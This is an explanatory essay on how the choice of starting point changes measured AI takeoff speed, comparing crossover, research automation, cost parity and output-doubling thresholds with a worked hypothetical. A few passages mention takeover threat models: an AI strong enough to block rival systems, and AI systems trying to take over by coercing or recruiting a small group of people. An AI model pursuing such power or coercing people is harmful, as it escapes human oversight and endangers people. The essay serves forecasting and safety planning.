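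Kokotajlo and Lifland describe one way this could happen in AI research. Suppose AI develops good research taste early but is slow to master coding. It may match the median researcher well before it becomes a superhuman coder, because good taste can make up for weaker coding. By the time it becomes a superhuman coder, it will already have most of what it needs to match the best researcher. If taste develops late instead, AI will match the median researcher closer to the time it becomes a superhuman coder, and will then need longer to match the best. Early taste therefore lengthens the stage from median researcher to superhuman coder and shortens the stage from superhuman coder to best researcher. Compared with late taste, it could make takeoff slower when timed from the median researcher but faster when timed from the superhuman coder.

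In the AI Futures Model, simulations that reach the superhuman coder early also tend to progress quickly afterward. Among those that reach it in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up more sharply than in AI 2027, about twice the share among all simulations. One reason is that the model assumes research taste tends to improve quickly when coding does.

Kokotajlo isn't sure that shorter timelines go with faster takeoffs. If AI takes longer to reach the starting threshold, companies will have far more compute by then, so he suspects takeoff could be extremely fast. In that case, the worlds that take longest to get from typical-worker parity to the automated coder could be the quickest to get from there to superintelligence, and which worlds had the fastest takeoffs would depend on where the clock started.

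## Arguments over which starting point to use

The choice of starting point can determine which of two takeoffs counts as faster, so the choice needs a reason. People's reasons differ mainly because they measure takeoff for different purposes. Some want to time a change in how AI improves, while others want to know how long governments and the public will have to react.

### When AI takes over its own improvement

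The case for starting the clock at crossover, or at the full automation of AI research, is that the cause of progress changes there. Until then, people do most of the work of improving AI and progress can't go much faster than they do, so a clock started earlier would partly measure how fast human engineers work. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, describes the common belief that human slowness will no longer hold back development once machines take over the design of smarter machines.

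Bostrom's own formula supports this up to a point. As *Superintelligence 6* summarises it,

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. After crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so each improvement increases the effort put into the next one.

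But the formula doesn't produce a jump in the pace of progress at crossover. Suppose recalcitrance stays constant, people supply one unit of effort, and the AI supplies a growing amount. When the AI supplies 0.9 units, progress is 1.9 times as fast as with people alone. At crossover it is twice as fast, and at 1.1 units it is 2.1 times as fast. Bostrom also expects human-level AI to attract more interest and investment. If that tripled the human effort, progress would speed up, but the AI would have to supply three units instead of one to reach crossover.

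Well before crossover, the feedback can be too weak to detect. In Grace's Google example, even instant search would speed the company up by only about 0.5%, because employees spend so little time searching. The company's products may come to help with the rest of the work one task at a time. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes a similar view held by the researcher Eric Drexler, who sees self-improvement as a continuum from the whole world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself, with hardly any outside help.

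Extra effort may not speed up technological progress much. Grace found surprisingly little relationship between government funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, and several measures of improvement in the technologies. She chose this example before seeing the data, but it is only one example.

Full automation of AI research is easier to define than crossover, but the pace of AI progress may not change at that point. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model AI progress as a set of feedback loops and find that full automation doesn't guarantee self-sustaining acceleration. Progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, or if a shortage of computing power held research back. AI research could also speed up substantially before AI has fully automated it, a possibility that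 Anthropic's assessment of these risks overlooked, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

Another option is to start the clock at *self-sustaining acceleration*, Cunningham and colleagues' term for the point at which AI systems alone can keep AI progress speeding up, without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They estimate how close this point is using a calibration in which research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms both triple each year, so steady progress has required effort to double whenever efficiency doubled. For acceleration to sustain itself, each doubling of efficiency must improve AI enough to double research productivity.

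They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents launched is 9%.

That would put the start of the clock in the future, but the estimate depends heavily on which efficiency figure is used. The threefold growth in efficiency covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold growth for the whole training process. If that figure is used and everything else stays the same, the required gain falls to about 7% per point, and the clock would already be running.

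The acceleration might also stop. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that step's computing power to zero, training would still need half as much as before, and AI could do nothing more to reduce it. Cunningham and colleagues think such growth spurts are likely. A clock started by one of these spurts might start years before the acceleration that leads to superintelligence.

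Outsiders would struggle to date any of these events. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and measuring that requires direct evidence from inside the companies. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write that no single measure tracks automation or its effects perfectly. They recommend combining several, such as how researchers divide their time and the share of a company's research spending that goes on capital rather than labour.

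A gradual change can still be large. If progress is twice as fast at crossover and ten times as fast a few years later, dating crossover six months too early matters little for a ten-year takeoff but a great deal for a one-year takeoff. Some forecasts that start with automated research put takeoff at less than a year. This starting point therefore suits the question of whether AI can drive an intelligence explosion by itself, but people may be able to date it only in hindsight.

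### The first capable system at any price

The case for starting the clock at any-cost parity is that people may react to the first capable system even if almost nobody can afford it. Governments, for example, may act before AI speeds up research.

Chan and colleagues give a reason to count from such an early date. Understanding a new technology and developing responses already takes years, and institutions may not speed up along with AI. Suppose a law takes three years to prepare, and AI takes two years to get from any-cost parity to human-cost parity (both figures are invented). The law would come into force one year after AI becomes as cheap as people if work on it starts at any-cost parity, but three years after if work starts at human-cost parity.

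An expensive system can also matter directly. An AI that costs $10,000 an hour would cost about $88 million a year to run around the clock, and a government might pay that for an outstanding weapons designer.

However, a costly demonstration may change very little. People might dismiss it as a stunt, and some writers argue that social pressure could keep people from acting until it is too late, even if they could see rapid progress coming. Working technology can also take a long time to spread. Cotra and Lee discuss the example of delivery robots in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, once visited a university to look at a company's robots and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere. If useful robots can spread that slowly, an AI that costs a hundred times as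 much as a person may affect very few people's lives.

One option is to start the clock when people could first respond, whether or not they do. This suits planners who want to know how much time they have, as long as the system is demonstrated publicly. If a company keeps its system secret for a year, the interval includes a year in which nobody outside the company could have responded. Governments might also respond to much weaker systems, in which case the clock should start earlier.

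### Before human level

Weaker AI may transform the economy or speed up research before any system matches a person at everything. For this reason, Davidson started his clock when AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, and AI Impacts (2014) warns that predictions about human-level AI may apply before AI technically reaches that level. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues cited figures showing that AI generated half of the new code at Google and that 47% of developers used AI tools daily.

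Some feedback can start before AI does any research. When a better model earns more money, its developer can buy more chips and train a still better one. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening.

However, a clock that starts early may measure ordinary technological change rather than AI takeoff. In 1700 most people worked in farming, and machines have since taken over most of that work without coming close to general intelligence. A clock that started when machines could do 20% of the work people did in 1700 would have started long before the first computer and would still be running today.

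The length of such an interval is also a poor measure of how suddenly things change. Suppose two worlds both take ten years to get from 20% automation to superintelligence. In one, AI improves steadily throughout. In the other, it takes nine and a half years to reach human level and then becomes superintelligent within six months. Both takeoffs last ten years, but people in the second world have much less time to react to human-level AI.

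Forecasters can distinguish these worlds by giving a second figure for the time after human level, as Davidson did, but they then have to define human level. The total is still more useful to anyone who could start preparing at the earlier point. A government that needs eight years to train safety inspectors could finish in either world if it began when AI reached 20%.

### Dropping the human baseline

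Grace objects to the term "human-level" because it suggests a machine that competes with people as an equal. Since an AI's skills develop at different rates, the first machine to match people at everything would already be far ahead of them at some things, such as arithmetic.

By the time an AI matches people at every skill it needs, it could be far ahead of them at some. Suppose it needs ten skills, one of them reaches human speed each year, and each doubles in speed every year after that. When the last skill reaches human speed, the first has doubled nine times, so the AI is 512 times as fast as a person at that skill.

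The choice of starting point affects one of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a fast takeoff. He suggests that an AI could quickly become much more capable after reaching human level by reading the whole internet. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why the AI wouldn't have done that already, while it was still learning to read. Today's language models learn from a large part of the internet long before they can match people at everything. Another reader replied that a weaker AI might be unable to use such resources, but admitted that someone would then have to explain why the ability appears so suddenly.

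An AI that is already superhuman in many ways when it reaches human level could have a shorter takeoff, because it starts closer to superintelligence. But its takeoff could instead be longer than Bostrom expects, because it has already made the easy gains.

AI Impacts considered a looser standard, under which an AI only has to be competitive with a person and can make up for missing skills with superhuman ones. This standard would already count some microscopes as superhuman, because companies will sometimes pay more for a microscope than for a worker. It therefore includes tools that can't make plans or put people out of work.

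Another response is to measure AI's effects on the world instead of comparing it with people. Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one, and fast otherwise. This avoids any list of human skills, but the four years and the one year are thresholds too. If output grew by 99% in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and by no more than that in any earlier four-year period, takeoff would count as fast, though one more percentage point of growth would have made it slow.

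People can apply this test only after output has doubled, either within a year or over four years, so they can't use it to identify the kind of takeoff until the takeoff is already well under way. To start a clock, they must also choose a starting point, such as the beginning of the four-year doubling, a period in which growth would have to average 19% a year.

Some critics of Bostrom's definition prefer thresholds tied to strategic power. They ask whether an AI can match an average engineer's technical abilities in at least one rich, messy area of science, and whether it is strong enough to stop anyone from deploying a rival system. The first test brings back the human baseline, along with the question of which engineers count. The second needs no human baseline, but its result depends on how strong the rivals are. The same AI might be able to stop competitors who are two years behind but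 not those who are two months behind.

Cotra's self-sufficient AI population, which could keep growing if every human died, doesn't depend on a human skill level, but she expects its arrival to be hard to date. In Planned Obsolescence, she predicts a period in which AI does most of the research, there are many robots, people still do a few tasks, and nobody is sure whether the AI systems could manage without them.

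In her conversation with Lee, Cotra suggests weaker versions based on how many people AI still needs. She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, and would like someone to track the number as it falls. Once it is in the thousands or hundreds, AI systems that tried to take over might need to coerce or recruit only a small group. But a clock based on this number could start when AI needs a million people, a thousand or none.

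Lee's forecasts show how much the choice of starting point could matter. He thinks AI could run a society by giving people instructions through earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace those people affordably. His median forecast for full self-sufficiency is 50 years away, while Cotra thinks it will more likely than not come within ten years. Cotra also thinks superintelligent AI might achieve self-sufficiency by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves. In that case, superintelligence would come before self-sufficiency, and a takeoff interval measured from self-sufficiency would be negative.

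### An expensive researcher

A hypothetical AI matches the top researchers in every scientific field, but costs fifty times as much as they do and can't run a laboratory unaided. It needs people to set its priorities and decide when to abandon a project. Its developer employs 1,000 AI researchers at $1 million a year each and can spend another $1 billion a year on the AI, which buys the equivalent of 20 researchers.

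Crossover hasn't happened if only this AI is counted. The AI does the work of 20 researchers out of 1,020, or about 2%. If each copy did as much as ten ordinary staff members, its share would rise to 17%, still well short of half. AI research also still needs people, so it isn't fully automated. Nor does the AI meet the stricter standard that Cunningham and colleagues call "R&D automatability", which requires AI to make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, autonomously and at equal cost.

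If the clock starts with the first broadly capable system, whatever its price, then it has already started. A system can be broadly capable without being able to run a laboratory. Someone who also requires AI to replace laboratory directors would say the clock hasn't started.

By Davidson's test, this AI can't automate any task where it costs fifty times as much as a person, because adopting it wouldn't be profitable. But cheaper, weaker systems probably came first. If they could profitably take over a fifth of the world's cognitive work, takeoff has already started by his definition.

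Of the starting points that don't use a human baseline, only the engineer test is met. Twenty more researchers won't double world output in four years, and an AI that can't run a laboratory presumably can't run the mines and power stations that a self-sufficient population needs.

The next table also shows what would happen if the AI became fifty times cheaper, or if it learned to run a laboratory but its price stayed the same.

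| Start of the clock | Original case | Fifty times cheaper | Able to run a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | no | yes | no |
| R&D automatability | no | no | no |
| First capable system at any price | yes | yes | yes |
| 20% of cognitive tasks | probably | probably | probably |
| Four-year doubling of world output | no | not at first | no |
| An average engineer in one field | yes | yes | yes |
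| Self-sufficient AI population | no | no | no |

If the price falls tenfold a year, it takes 1.7 years to fall fiftyfold. The same $1 billion then buys 1,000 copies, which do at least as much research as the 1,000 employees. If each copy does the work of ten employees, 100 copies are enough, and crossover comes after about eight months. This assumes that the copies get credit for their own work. Someone who credits the people who set the copies' priorities could say that crossover still hasn't happened.

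If the AI instead learns to run a laboratory, AI research could continue without any people, which is what Cotra calls adequacy, but only with 20 copies doing the work. The AI could make the same improvements as human researchers without their help, but not at the same cost, so the R&D automatability clock starts only when it has also become fifty times cheaper.
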